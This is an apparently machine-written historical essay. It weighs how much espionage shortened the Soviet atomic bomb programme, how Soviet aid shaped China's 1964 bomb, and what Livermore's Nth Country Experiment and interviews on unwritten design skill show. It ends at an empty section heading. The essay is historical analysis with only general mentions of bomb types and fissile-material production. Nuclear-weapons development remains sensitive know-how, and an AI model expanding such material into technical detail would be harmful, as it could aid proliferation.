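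They might also have suspected the problem earlier. The stray neutrons come from spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being struck by a neutron. Two of Kurchatov's students, Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, had discovered this process in uranium before the war. Even a late discovery would not necessarily have delayed the test. Los Alamos tested an implosion bomb about a year after giving up the plutonium gun in July 1944. If a Soviet team had started in December 1947 and worked as fast, it would have had a design by the end of 1948, some months before there was enough plutonium for a bomb. But the Soviet team was far smaller than Los Alamos, and a slower team would have delayed the test.

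Khariton considered the stolen design the largest contribution. He told Higgins that American plans had brought the test forward by two or three years, and he remembered one cross-section of the bomb as particularly helpful. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Beria insisted on an exact copy, though Holloway doubts that the copy was exact in every detail, because perfect copying costs more. Peter Kapitsa, the most eminent Soviet physicist, objected in a letter to Stalin in November 1945, arguing that the American way was long and expensive and that Soviet scientists should find their own. He soon lost his post as director of his institute.

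Copying still took a lot of work. Khariton had sketches but not all the calculations behind them, so his team had to redo the calculations. It also had to watch for planted information. Separate accounts from Fuchs and Hall must have helped with this, since a deception would have had to pass through both men. KB-11, the design bureau Khariton ran at Sarov, also set off more than 100 tons of explosives in experiments on the first bomb.

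Kovalchuk and colleagues say that the intelligence would have been useless without such work, but they still credit the intelligence with saving about a year. A legend passed on by the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev suggests how both claims can be true. When theorists brought Kurchatov a new result, he would compare it with a stolen document in his safe and sometimes send them away to try again. In this account, the theorists did all the work themselves, but a wrong answer set them back a few days instead of leading to a failed experiment months later.

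### What it could not supply

Kurchatov also needed uranium, which the documents he read could not supply. Soviet mines produced only 2 tons of uranium in concentrated ore in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945, according to Chernyshev. The first reactor, F-1, an experimental reactor in Moscow, held almost 48 tons of uranium metal and oxide. At the 1945 rate, the mines would have needed about seven years to produce that much. The first production reactor, which made the plutonium for the bomb, held another 150 tons.

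The United States and Britain were trying to keep the Soviet Union short of uranium. Besides buying up ore, the Americans removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to come under Soviet occupation. American aircraft had already bombed the plant north of Berlin that made uranium metal for the German project, on Groves's orders. Soviet intelligence knew what the Americans were doing, but the Soviet Union still did not get the uranium they had removed.

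In May 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to Germany and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt. Khariton recalled Kurchatov telling him that this had saved a year in building the first reactor. Chernyshev quotes the same remark as "several years". One year is more plausible, because in 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in their zone of Germany, and would not have depended on their old mines for long. Even so, the oxide may have saved as much time as Kovalchuk and colleagues credit to all the intelligence combined.

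The Soviet Union took enough uranium from German stocks to make 150 to 200 tons of metal, roughly the combined amount in F-1 and the production reactor. German specialists helped turn it into fuel. The chemist Nikolaus Riehl became a Hero of Socialist Labour after the 1949 test, the only German to receive the honour, for his large part in producing pure uranium metal.

Lend-Lease, the programme through which the United States supplied its wartime allies, gave the Soviet Union very little uranium. George Racey Jordan, an American officer who oversaw the air route from Montana to Siberia, later used Soviet inventories to compile a list of shipments. It includes about 640 kilograms of uranium compounds and one kilogram of metal, together just over 1% of what F-1 needed. Lend-Lease also delivered whole factories for products such as synthetic rubber, with their drawings and manuals. These must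 have helped Soviet industry in general, but nobody can say how much they helped the bomb project.

Western control of uranium probably slowed the Soviet project, though by much less than Groves expected. By 1949 the Soviet Union had accumulated a quarter as much natural uranium as the United States, about 73% of it from Germany and Czechoslovakia. Its supply in 1949 alone was 86% of the American supply that year.

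More than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951. About 200,000 of them were mining in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and over 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union. More than 200,000 worked in construction and about 100,000 in laboratories and plants. Chernyshev gives a total of only 63,208 for the same year, but he may be leaving out the miners and builders, which would bring the two counts much closer. On either count, the designers were a tiny part of the project, and the stolen design could spare only them any design work. In 1947 KB-11, where they worked, employed 1,285 people, of whom 36 were researchers and 86 were engineers or technicians.

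Reactors and chemical plants took longer to build than planned. The original schedule called for a bomb test in 1947, but F-1, which was only an experimental reactor, did not start until 25 December 1946. In January 1947 Stalin called the committee and its leading scientists to the Kremlin, heard how far behind they were, and punished nobody. The delays came from a lack of pure graphite, uranium metal and working plants. Stolen information could show how the Americans had obtained these, but it could do little else to help.

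| Date | Design | Material |
|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Fuchs describes the American bomb | Almost no Soviet uranium |
| July 1946 | Khariton signs the first specification | |
| December 1946 | | F-1 starts in Moscow |
| June 1948 | | The production reactor reaches full power in the Urals |
| During 1948 | KB-11 is due to begin four further designs | |
| December 1948 | | The plant for extracting plutonium opens |
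| February 1949 | | The plutonium metal plant opens |
| Mid-1949 | | Enough plutonium for one bomb |
| August 1949 | First test | The metal plant finishes the bomb's plutonium parts |

Holloway recalled in his interview that the project had to close its first reactor for a year. That is hard to fit into these dates, because only about a year passed between the production reactor's start and the completion of enough plutonium. The stoppage must have been shorter, or he was thinking of a longer run of problems. Either way, the bomb exploded within weeks of the completion of its plutonium parts. The Soviets had had the design for four years, so by then it was evidently not what was delaying the project.

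### When an early design saves time

This does not settle how much the design was worth, because a bomb needs both fissile material and a design. The test date is therefore the date when the later of the two is ready, plus assembly time. All the dates in the table below are invented. In every row, assembly takes six months and the stolen design is ready in January 1948.

| Invented case | Material ready | Design ready without spying | Test without spying | Test with spying | Time saved |
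|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow home design | January 1949 | January 1951 | July 1951 | July 1949 | 2 years |
| Fast home design | January 1949 | July 1948 | July 1949 | July 1949 | None |
| Fast home design, and spying speeds up the material | January 1950 without spying, January 1949 with it | July 1948 | July 1950 | July 1949 | 1 year |

If the project's own bomb design would be slow to finish, stealing one makes a design ready three years earlier but brings the test forward by only two, because the project must still wait for plutonium. If its own design would be fast, the stolen one is ready six months sooner, but the test happens no sooner because the plutonium isn't ready. If the spies also help with reactors, the project can gain a year even when the stolen bomb design saves no time.

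It is a mistake to estimate the time saved by each stolen secret separately and add the results, because a test needs both a design and material. Suppose that without spying the Soviets' own design would be ready in January 1951 and the material in January 1950. Stealing only the bomb design would save one year, since the test would then wait for material. Stealing only the reactor secrets would save nothing, since the test would still wait for the design. Stealing both would save two years.

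In every row of the table, the test with spying takes place in July 1949, and the design is finished a year before the plutonium is ready. The real project of 1949 looks much the same. Its dates fit equally well with a large saving of time and with Gordin's suggestion that there may have been none, because they don't show when Soviet physicists would have finished a design of their own.

Some evidence suggests that spying also sped up production of the bomb's nuclear material. Yakov Terletsky, a physicist who joined the secret police's atomic intelligence department after the war, recalled that it held about 10,000 pages of reports, covering reactor types and uranium separation plants as well as the bomb. If these papers shortened the reactor work by even a few months, the spying saved time, whether or not the stolen design did. This possibility is the main weakness in the argument that the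 theft was worthless because plutonium was the bottleneck.

### Whether the 1951 test shows the date without spying

On 24 September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a second plutonium bomb, which Khariton described as his team's own design, much smaller than the American one and twice as powerful. The Nuclear Weapon Archive puts its yield at 38,000 tons of TNT, against 22,000 for the first. The second test suggests 1951 as a possible date for when the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb without spies. It came 25 months after the first test, which fits Khariton's estimate of two or three years, and it falls within Holloway's range of 1951 or 1952. These estimates may not be independent evidence for that date, since both men knew about the second test and may have had it in mind.

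A Soviet design probably could have been ready well before September 1951. Khariton's team set its own design aside to copy the American one, and would otherwise have kept working on it. Some of the improvements in the second bomb existed before the first test, but Beria had prevented the designers from using them. By 1948 KB-11 was also due to start on four more designs, including a hydrogen bomb, so its staff were not working on one weapon full-time.

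The date of the second test also depended on factors besides the bomb's design. After August 1949 the Soviet Union no longer needed to prove that it could build a bomb, and it had to repair a hastily built and dangerous production system. The Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes the two-year gap between the tests to this repair work. Khariton mentioned a shortage of plutonium and told Higgins that the country may have had no bombs during the gap. By another count, the country had five copies of the first bomb by the end of 1950. If so, the government had enough plutonium for an earlier test but chose to use it for weapons.

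There are also reasons to think that a first bomb without spying could have come later than 1951. The second bomb used implosion, and its designers had already spent several years studying an American implosion design and repeating the calculations, and had seen it work in a test. They knew from Fuchs why a plutonium gun would fail. Stolen reports may also have saved time in producing their plutonium. A team without this help would have had to discover that problem, find a solution and risk a failed first test.

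The 1951 bomb was thus the second from a programme that had already benefited from espionage. Without spies, Khariton's team would have started on its own design sooner but known less, and the dates of the two Soviet tests cannot show whether the earlier start or the lesser knowledge would have mattered more.

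## What Soviet aid gave China and what China did alone

The Soviet Union taught China much of what its own spies had stolen from the United States. It also supplied machines and engineers, which spies could not, but withdrew before the work was finished. The official Chinese history credits the bomb to self-reliant Chinese scientists, but Soviet veterans of the aid program say they had explained almost everything before they left.

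*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) traces the aid through Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with participants. It concludes that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the aid, but that the Soviets held back more than they later admitted. *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (Ichikawa, 2019) emphasizes the aid more, relying on letters by Kurchatov and the recollections of Evgeny Negin, a senior bomb designer at Sarov.

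### The agreements of 1955 to 1958

In April 1954, before Mao had approved a bomb, Kurchatov and the minister responsible for the Soviet nuclear industry proposed sending China a research reactor, a cyclotron, heavy water and several tons of uranium metal. They wanted to match US nuclear aid to its allies, and they expected China to end up with better research equipment than France. Ichikawa thinks Soviet physicists, whom the Cold War had cut off from Western science, also wanted to meet Chinese colleagues who had recently worked in the West.

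When Mao asked Khrushchev for help with nuclear weapons in October 1954, Khrushchev replied that Soviet weapons already protected China and that the money would be better spent on the economy. He offered only a small research reactor. Shen and Xia argue that he offered even that because he wanted Mao's support in his fight for control of the Soviet leadership. Mao intended from the start to use the peaceful aid as a foundation for weapons. At the meeting that approved the programme on 15 January 1955, he said that China would succeed with Soviet help and could also succeed without it.

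The two governments signed six nuclear agreements in under four years. In January 1955 they agreed to prospect for uranium together, and in April the Soviet Union promised the reactor, the cyclotron and training for Chinese physicists. Two agreements in 1956 gave China control of its uranium mines and added Soviet help with nuclear plants and laboratories, but none of the four covered weapons.

Khrushchev agreed to help with weapons after rivals tried to remove him in June 1957. He sent an envoy to ask Mao's views, and Mao backed him. Within weeks the Soviet government said it was willing to discuss weapons, and on 15 October 1957 the two sides signed an accord covering a complete atomic industry. The Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and help in designing a test site. The last of the six agreements, in September 1958,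 scheduled the projects for completion in 1959 or 1960. Ichikawa cites a Russian source that dates a secret agreement on the bomb model to May 1957. October is more likely, because in June the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing was still telling the Chinese he had no instructions on the subject.

Historians disagree about what the Soviet Union wanted in return. In their 1988 history *China Builds the Bomb*, John Lewis and Xue Litai argued that Moscow had promised full assistance in the winter of 1955–56 to get Chinese uranium ore. Shen and Xia reject this, because in July 1956 the Soviet government proposed to withdraw its investment from the Chinese mines. Kurchatov did mention the ore in a second letter recommending aid, but the timing of the weapons accord fits Khrushchev's political troubles much better than a desire for ore. That motive made the aid unreliable, because Khrushchev had less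 reason to continue it once he was secure.

In the accord, Moscow promised to help China build its own nuclear weapons. Seven months later, in a May 1958 National Intelligence Estimate, American intelligence predicted instead that the Soviet Union might station nuclear weapons in China by 1962, almost certainly under Soviet control.

### The lectures and the missing prototype

Soviet bomb designers, including Negin, were in China from 18 June to 2 August 1958 to explain how a nuclear weapon is made. Nikolai Pavlov, a senior official in the Soviet atomic ministry, had told specialists going to China that the Chinese wanted to produce a bomb and that "we should tell them how to do it". But each designer could lecture only on the part of a 1951 Soviet bomb that he had been responsible for. The Soviet leadership had refused a proposal to share anything more advanced.

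Even with these limits, the lectures were generous. The Soviet bombs of 1951 were better than the first Soviet bomb, and Chinese scientists heard about them from people who had built them and could answer questions, whereas Khariton had only stolen papers. The lecturers recalled that the Chinese got all they wanted within Moscow's limits.

Other visitors were less forthcoming. According to a 1957 report to the Soviet leadership, several specialists sent to China as teachers had never received instructions about what they could disclose. Fearing punishment, they said little or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. Officials from the Soviet defence ministry could not show the Chinese working models of atomic weapons, according to a history published by the Wilson Center. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who directed the Chinese programme, believed that the Soviets wanted China to copy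 outdated equipment and stay well behind. Khrushchev later claimed to have kept no secrets from the Chinese, but Shen and Xia call this an exaggeration.

In April 1958 Khrushchev was still assuring Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, that the bomb model would come quickly. He changed his mind after China began shelling the Taiwan-held island of Jinmen that August. Mao had not consulted him, although the attack risked a war with the United States in which the Soviet Union would have had to defend China.

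A dispute over an American missile made matters worse. During the crisis, a Sidewinder fired by a Taiwanese aircraft landed in China without exploding. The Soviets asked to examine it, but the Chinese stalled for months and then handed it over without a crucial part of its guidance system. The Soviets suspected that the Chinese had lost the part or kept it. Shen and Xia write that Khrushchev angrily withdrew an offer of missile technology and finally decided to withhold the bomb model as well.

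Soviet officials spent months making excuses. They asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for the model, rejected it as insecure, and approved it after the Chinese tightened security. According to one Russian account, the model and its documents were by then in sealed railway cars, where guards watched them day and night for about half a year.

On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership approved a letter telling Beijing that it would not send the model for now. The letter said that news of the transfer could wreck Soviet talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban, and that Moscow and Beijing could reconsider in about two years. It also argued that the delay would not harm China, because China needed at least two more years to produce fissile material and would have no use for the design until then.

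The Chinese later named their bomb Project 596, after the date of the letter, June 1959. In July Zhou told the responsible ministers that China would start from the beginning and build the bomb in eight years. Their ministry planned to make a breakthrough in three years, master the technology in five and have bombs in stock in eight. China tested its first bomb about five years and three months after Zhou's instruction.

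Other Soviet help continued for another year, with slower deliveries and stricter rules on what specialists could say. The specialists at the Institute of Atomic Energy left in June 1960, and the last Soviet nuclear advisers had gone by 23 August. They took important blueprints with them, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called Moscow's refusal to supply the model a blunder. The refusal came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow with no means of influencing it.

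### What the Soviets left behind

The Soviet Union had promised to help build 30 nuclear industrial projects, but only nine were complete in September 1960. Soviet suppliers had delivered all or nearly all the equipment for 13, and another nine had to shut down because equipment and materials had not arrived. Designs were finished or nearly finished for 16. Chinese engineers had not yet mastered some of the key technology and often had to start projects over.

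| Component | What the Soviets supplied | Unfinished or withheld | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore prospecting | Geologists and equipment from 1955 | Much of the mining | Found early deposits itself and ran the mines from 1956 |
| Enrichment plant | Machines and specialists for the plant at Lanzhou | The last installation specialists left in July 1960 | Finished the plant and produced highly enriched uranium in January 1964 |
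| Reactors | A research reactor, working by June 1958 | A plutonium reactor, only at its foundations | Stopped building the plutonium reactor, then resumed later |
| Training | Teaching for about 260 people in nuclear engineering, and research posts near Moscow | Teaching at the Institute of Atomic Energy ended in June 1960 | Planned to move about 10,000 graduates, officials and workers into the field in 1956 |
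| Weapons laboratory | Help with a base in Qinghai province modelled on Sarov | The base | Did most of the design work in Beijing until about 1964 |
| Test site | Help with design and construction | Advisers left four years before the test | Prepared and carried out the test |
| Bomb design | Lectures in 1958 on a 1951 bomb | The prototype and its blueprints | Produced a preliminary theoretical design by March 1963 |
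| Final production | Apparently little, since China was still asking in 1959 for equipment to make the "final products" | That equipment | Made and assembled the bomb in 1964 |

Accounts differ on how many Soviet specialists did this work. A former Chinese vice-minister remembered more than 1,000 in his ministry, while Russian sources count 640 in the nuclear programme. The training figures are also uncertain. A former head of the Institute of Physics recalled that it had about 60 nuclear physicists in May 1957 and 6,000 in November 1959. The second number must include other staff, because no country could train that many physicists in two and a half years.

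The Lanzhou enrichment plant was the most valuable thing the Soviets left. According to the official Chinese history, which Ichikawa quotes, the plant's main part was "basically completed" when Soviet support stopped. This is strong evidence because the history's editors wanted to celebrate Chinese self-reliance. Negin recalled that the Soviet Union supplied machines for gaseous diffusion, the main method of enrichment, and also dismantled a large electromagnetic separator in Moscow and sent it to China.

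Shen and Xia quote a study by two Chinese scholars, Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, who found that the Soviets held back advanced technology for the diffusion plant, in particular the barrier, the porous material through which the uranium gas passes. The two accounts are compatible if the Soviets delivered older machines without explaining how to make their most difficult part. China would then have had a plant but struggled to repair or extend it.

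The Lanzhou uranium plant was nearly finished, but the plutonium reactor had barely been started. Workers had just finished excavating the site and pouring concrete for the foundations, and nobody had yet decided how to proceed with the plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel. Chinese officials shut down the project and concentrated on uranium. This largely explains why the first Chinese bomb used uranium, whereas the first Soviet one used plutonium.

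The two projects also give a rough idea of how much time the near-complete plant saved. Lanzhou produced its first highly enriched uranium about three and a half years after the advisers left. The plutonium project did not produce weapons-grade material until September 1968, about eight years after they left, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The gap of nearly five years overstates the benefit of the Soviet head start at Lanzhou, because some of it came from China's own decision to stop work on the reactor. But it does suggest that without that head start, China would have produced fissile material considerably later than 1964.

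### How long China took

The project's official Chinese name refers to June 1959 as its beginning. Three other starting dates are at least as defensible, and how fast China appears to have been depends on which one is used. For comparison, the Soviet Union took four years and one month from Hiroshima to its first test.

| Starting point | Date | Time to the test of 16 October 1964 | Longer than the Soviet Union after Hiroshima by |
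|---|---|---|---|
| Mao approves a weapons programme | 15 January 1955 | 9 years 9 months | 5 years 8 months |
| The Soviet Union promises a prototype | 15 October 1957 | 7 years | 2 years 11 months |
| The Soviet Union refuses to send it | 20 June 1959 | 5 years 4 months | 1 year 3 months |
| The last advisers leave | 23 August 1960 | 4 years 2 months | 1 month |

China took more than twice as long as the Soviet Union to build a bomb if the count starts in 1955, and about as long if it starts in 1960. But the later starting points leave out the time spent on earlier work. In August 1960 China had a nearly finished enrichment plant, a working research reactor, Soviet-trained people, and notes from the 1958 lectures. In August 1945 the Soviet Union had a detailed stolen design but no reactor and very little uranium.

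The Soviet programme began before Hiroshima. Stalin ordered research into a bomb in September 1942, six years and 11 months before the first Soviet test. The closest Chinese equivalent is Mao's decision in 1955, though it was more ambitious. Counting from these decisions, China took nearly ten years to test a bomb and the Soviet Union took almost seven. The 1957 accord is a better match for Stalin's order for a crash programme in August 1945, since both marked the move from research to a full weapons industry. From those dates, China took seven years and the Soviet Union took four.

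China was thus about three years slower on each comparison. Neither pair of dates is an exact match, and the gap is weak evidence about the value of secrets, because China was also poorer and had a man-made famine in the middle of its programme. Mao's Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign he launched in 1958, led to an estimated 20 to 30 million deaths. The museum reports that research at the Qinghai base slowed drastically, and that an order to make Soviet equipment "more Chinese" made things worse. In 1961 officials debated whether to continue with the bomb, and Mao insisted on continuing.

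### Whether the missing prototype delayed the bomb

Chinese work on the bomb itself began late. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, writes that scientists at the Ninth Institute, the weapons institute in Beijing, started to explore the subject in early 1960. The ministry had set up the institute in 1958 to receive and study the Soviet data. Deng Jiaxian, who led its theoretical division, submitted a preliminary design for the first bomb in March 1963. On 20 November the Chinese tested the device without its uranium core. Lanzhou produced its first highly enriched uranium two months later.

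Judging by the programme's actual dates, the missing prototype probably delayed the test very little. With it, the designers might have finished a year or two sooner, but they would still have had no uranium to put in the bomb. The Soviet leaders had made the same argument in their letter of June 1959. It was a convenient excuse, and they badly underestimated the wait for fissile material, which lasted four and a half years. But they were right that producing the material would take longer than designing the bomb.

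The engineers' departure probably delayed China more. The September 1958 agreement had set 1959 or 1960 for completing the Soviet-aided projects. If Lanzhou had kept to that schedule, China could have had enriched uranium about three years before it did. Three years is a high estimate of the delay, because the Soviet Union had missed its own construction deadlines in the 1940s, and the famine would have slowed the work even if every adviser had stayed.

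The prototype would have mattered more if the engineers had also stayed. If uranium had been available in 1961, say, China would have been waiting for a design that its scientists had only just begun, and the prototype would have shortened the wait. It could not save time while Lanzhou was unfinished. But managers may have planned for the design and the uranium to be ready at nearly the same time, in which case they might have hurried the designers if the uranium had been coming sooner.

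The bomb that China exploded on 16 October 1964 was a uranium implosion device with a yield equal to 22,000 tons of TNT. Fat Man and the first Soviet bomb both used plutonium, so the Chinese could not simply have copied Fat Man. They also had no prototype to copy, but they had learned about implosion from Soviet designers.

### Scientists trained abroad, and the claim about Fuchs

China already had experienced physicists when Soviet help began. In a letter of April 1954, Kurchatov wrote that Chinese nuclear physics was at a low level overall but that the country had several excellent physicists. One had studied under Max Born, a founder of quantum mechanics. Ichikawa thinks this was Peng Huanwu, who became deputy director of the Ninth Institute in 1961. Another was probably Wang Ganchang, who later spent more than three years at Dubna, the international research institute near Moscow that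 the Soviet Union and its allies founded in 1956.

Qian Sanqiang, who had worked with the Joliot-Curies in Paris, led the main nuclear research institute and helped run the ministry responsible for the bomb. The Joliot-Curies continued to help after he left, and in 1951 Irène gave a Chinese radiochemist radium for nuclear research. The museum also suggests that China may have benefited from Joan Hinton, an American physicist who had worked on Fat Man and moved to China in 1948, but it gives no example of how she contributed to the bomb.

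People with foreign training probably mattered most after 1960, when Soviet instructions ran out and China needed scientists who could do original research. A few such scientists could train many others. Zhou Guangzhao had worked at Dubna, which he praised for its open discussion and creative research, and later became deputy head of the theoretical division that designed the weapons. His career also shows why it is hard to separate Soviet aid from Chinese talent, since he kept the experience he had gained at Dubna after the Soviets recalled their advisers.

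In *The Nuclear Express*, their 2009 history of nuclear proliferation, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claim that Fuchs himself helped China by briefing Qian in East Germany in 1959. The museum, which lists the book among its sources, repeats the story as fact and says that the two men spent the summer going over detailed designs of Fat Man.

The story is possible. Fuchs was in East Germany by then, China had just learned that it would not get the prototype, and Qian was the obvious person to send. Stillman had visited Chinese nuclear sites in the 1990s and could have heard about the meeting there. But the museum cites no document or witness for it. There was also little time to arrange the trip, since the Soviet embassy delivered the letter of refusal on 26 June and the museum dates Qian's journey to July.

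Even if the meeting took place, it may not have changed much. Fuchs could describe an American plutonium bomb of 1945, whereas Soviet designers had already lectured in Beijing on a better bomb of 1951. He might have filled gaps in their lectures or confirmed that they had told the truth. The Ninth Institute still took about three years to produce a preliminary design, which suggests that it didn't have a complete set of plans, although switching from plutonium to uranium would have taken time in any case.

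### Whether the bomb was China's own

*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports that Soviet leaders and scientists repeatedly claimed their help had shortened the Chinese programme by at least 15 years, but it disputes the figure. If they were right, China would not have tested a bomb on its own until 1979 at the earliest. The plutonium project suggests that this date is too late, because it produced weapons-grade material in 1968 from a reactor that had only its foundations in 1960. But the project doesn't fully test the claim, because China still had the benefit of Soviet training and several years of Soviet work on its mines, laboratories and other plants.

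The best argument for calling the bomb independent is that Chinese scientists finished the work that the Soviets had refused to complete. They designed a working bomb without a prototype, and used uranium where the first Soviet bomb had used plutonium. They brought the Lanzhou plant into operation after its installation team had left, made the uranium parts, and prepared and carried out the test. In 1967 they tested a hydrogen bomb, although Soviet experts had avoided their questions about how one worked. If China had only been following instructions, it would probably have got stuck when the instructions stopped.

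The best argument against the claim that China built its bomb alone is that the Soviets had done much of the slowest work before they left. China got its first enriched uranium from a plant that was nearly complete by then. It had to wait until 1968 for output from a site where they had laid only the foundations. Soviet specialists had also helped find uranium ore, trained many of the staff and explained how a bomb worked, which gave Chinese designers a proven approach to build on. China never received the prototype bomb, but it had already received most of what it needed to build a bomb without one.

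## A test of bomb design from public sources, and the role of unwritten skill

Soviet and Chinese designers both learned from people who had worked on earlier bombs, so neither programme shows how far a team could get on published knowledge alone. To find out, the Livermore laboratory in California asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb without using any secrets. The experiment began in the spring of 1964, a few months before the Chinese test, and three years later the laboratory told officials in Washington that the physicists had succeeded.

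That result suggests a follower with good physicists can do without a stolen design. Experienced weapons designers give a different reason to doubt the value of stolen plans. They say they know much that nobody has managed to write down.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Until 1960 American intelligence analysts asked which country would be the fourth to get the bomb. After France tested one that year, they began to talk about the "Nth country", meaning any state that might get the bomb next. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified American documents, thinks worry about the spread of nuclear weapons probably prompted the experiment, though Livermore's exact reasons remain unclear.

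Livermore first chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates at Berkeley and Illinois. Robert Selden, from Wisconsin, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular post at the laboratory. Their task was to produce a credible design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosion, meaning that even a few such weapons would change a small country's foreign relations. They could use published work and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information. They could communicate only in writing with the committee that followed their progress, because the organisers feared that an expert's raised eyebrow would reveal whether an idea was good.

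The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb, although they thought they could have finished a uranium gun-type design much sooner. They expected implosion to serve a country better in the long run and also found it a more interesting problem. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who wrote a critique for the laboratory's report, observed that a real government might care more about quick results.

The laboratory had allowed one year. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965, after about 20 months, and a final draft report in December 1966. The physicists worked part-time, so the total effort was about three person-years. A full-time team that chose the easier bomb could probably have finished much earlier.

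### Whether the bomb would have worked

Nobody built the bomb, but Livermore held a "hypothetical test" of it in April 1967. Dobson and Selden then presented their results at government offices, including the CIA and the State Department, in the style of an evening television news programme. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer who had edited the report, introduced the briefings and told audiences that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the team had used only public sources, and it had succeeded. A State Department notice of one briefing also described the design as workable.

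The public cannot check this verdict. The Department of Energy released part of the summary report in 1995 at the request of the National Security Archive, but removed the main conclusions, most of the design and the list of publications that the team had read. In the surviving text, the physicists conclude that their design was credible without a test and say that they saw no way to achieve the same for a hydrogen bomb. American law treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, so the team's work became secret even though its sources were in libraries. Withholding even the reading list suggests that knowing which publications matter would save a newcomer some time.

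The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) calls the outcome undetermined. It quotes Eby and Germain, who wrote that some of the team's figures disagreed with Livermore's own calculations, made with computer programs the team could not use. They thought the team's confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. The museum also quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who pointed out in 2012 that nothing in the summary report suggests anyone except the three physicists expected the bomb to work as designed.

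Wellerstein wrote before the Archive published the record of the briefings, in which Frank did endorse the result. Dobson also remembered Frank telling the team that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Dobson had reason to remember a compliment, but Frank was well placed to judge, having played a central part in developing the warhead for the Polaris missile. The bomb would probably have exploded, but Eby and Germain's criticism can still be right, because the team may have had poor grounds for being sure it would explode or for predicting the size of the explosion.

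Dobson and Selden did not learn that their design would work until Frank told them after their final briefing at Livermore. Physicists in a real Nth country would have had nobody like him to ask, and would probably have needed a test to be sure. Khariton's team, by contrast, was copying a bomb that had already exploded.

### What the experiment left out

| What a bomb project needs | What the Livermore team had |
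|---|---|
| Proof that a bomb can work | The explosions of 1945 |
| Scientific background | Two decades of publications on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors |
| A design | Its own, after about three person-years |
| Plutonium | None; the report estimated $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them |
| Workshops and explosives plants | None; the team assumed that the country had them |
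| A test | The opinion of Livermore's experts |

The report identified plutonium production as the main expense, and the plants would have employed several hundred people. This is consistent with the Soviet and Chinese programs, where producing fissile material took longer than designing the bomb.

The experiment cannot show how quickly the Livermore team would have produced a design if it had known only that a bomb was possible, because the team could also read twenty years of published research. This limits what its 20 months to a first design can tell us about the Soviet Union. At that pace, a Soviet team that started when Hiroshima was bombed would have had a design in the spring of 1947, two years before there was enough plutonium for a bomb, and the stolen design would have saved no time. But Soviet physicists in 1945 had nothing like Livermore's computers and far less to read, and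 the Smyth Report did not mention implosion.

The team was also unusually able. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory was selective and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory. Their report had a section on possible leaks of secrets, both there and in the open literature, but censors removed the details, so outsiders cannot tell how much the team may have learned that way.

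### Why designers doubt that plans are enough

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that a paper design is still far from a working bomb. They accepted that outsiders can produce designs, and cited reports that undergraduates at Princeton and MIT had drafted roughly feasible ones from unclassified documents. But they held that designing and making a working weapon also takes tacit knowledge, or unwritten skill. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the study with minor changes in *Knowing Machines*.

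Nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories gave interviews, on unclassified matters only. Designers said that even the best computer programs only approximated a real explosion. A prediction counted as "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25 per cent of it. Designers relied on what they called judgement to decide which parts of a calculation to trust. One had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and had given up. Even newcomers with the right background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to complete their training. One interviewee thought that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

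Factories also needed judgement. Parts often picked up small nicks and scratches, and it was impossible to specify in advance which ones mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 requests a month for each type of weapon to decide whether a damaged part was still fit to use.

Wartime Los Alamos gives some idea of how much work lay outside the theory. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought three experienced people, and perhaps as many younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had around 3,000 technical staff. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but much came from engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

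Later programmes took years even with plans to follow. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory, but Britain still needed five years to test a bomb. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a proven design and that Pakistan then took several years to master it. One official said that having instructions does not mean you can carry them out successfully at the first attempt.

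MacKenzie and Spinardi inferred that documents transfer less knowledge than people assume. A follower with only documents has to recreate the missing skill, and they saw no reason in principle why this should be easier than creating it the first time. They extended this argument to disarmament, which they also discussed in the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the skill could die out, and anyone who later wanted a bomb would partly have to reinvent it.

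### Objections to the interview study

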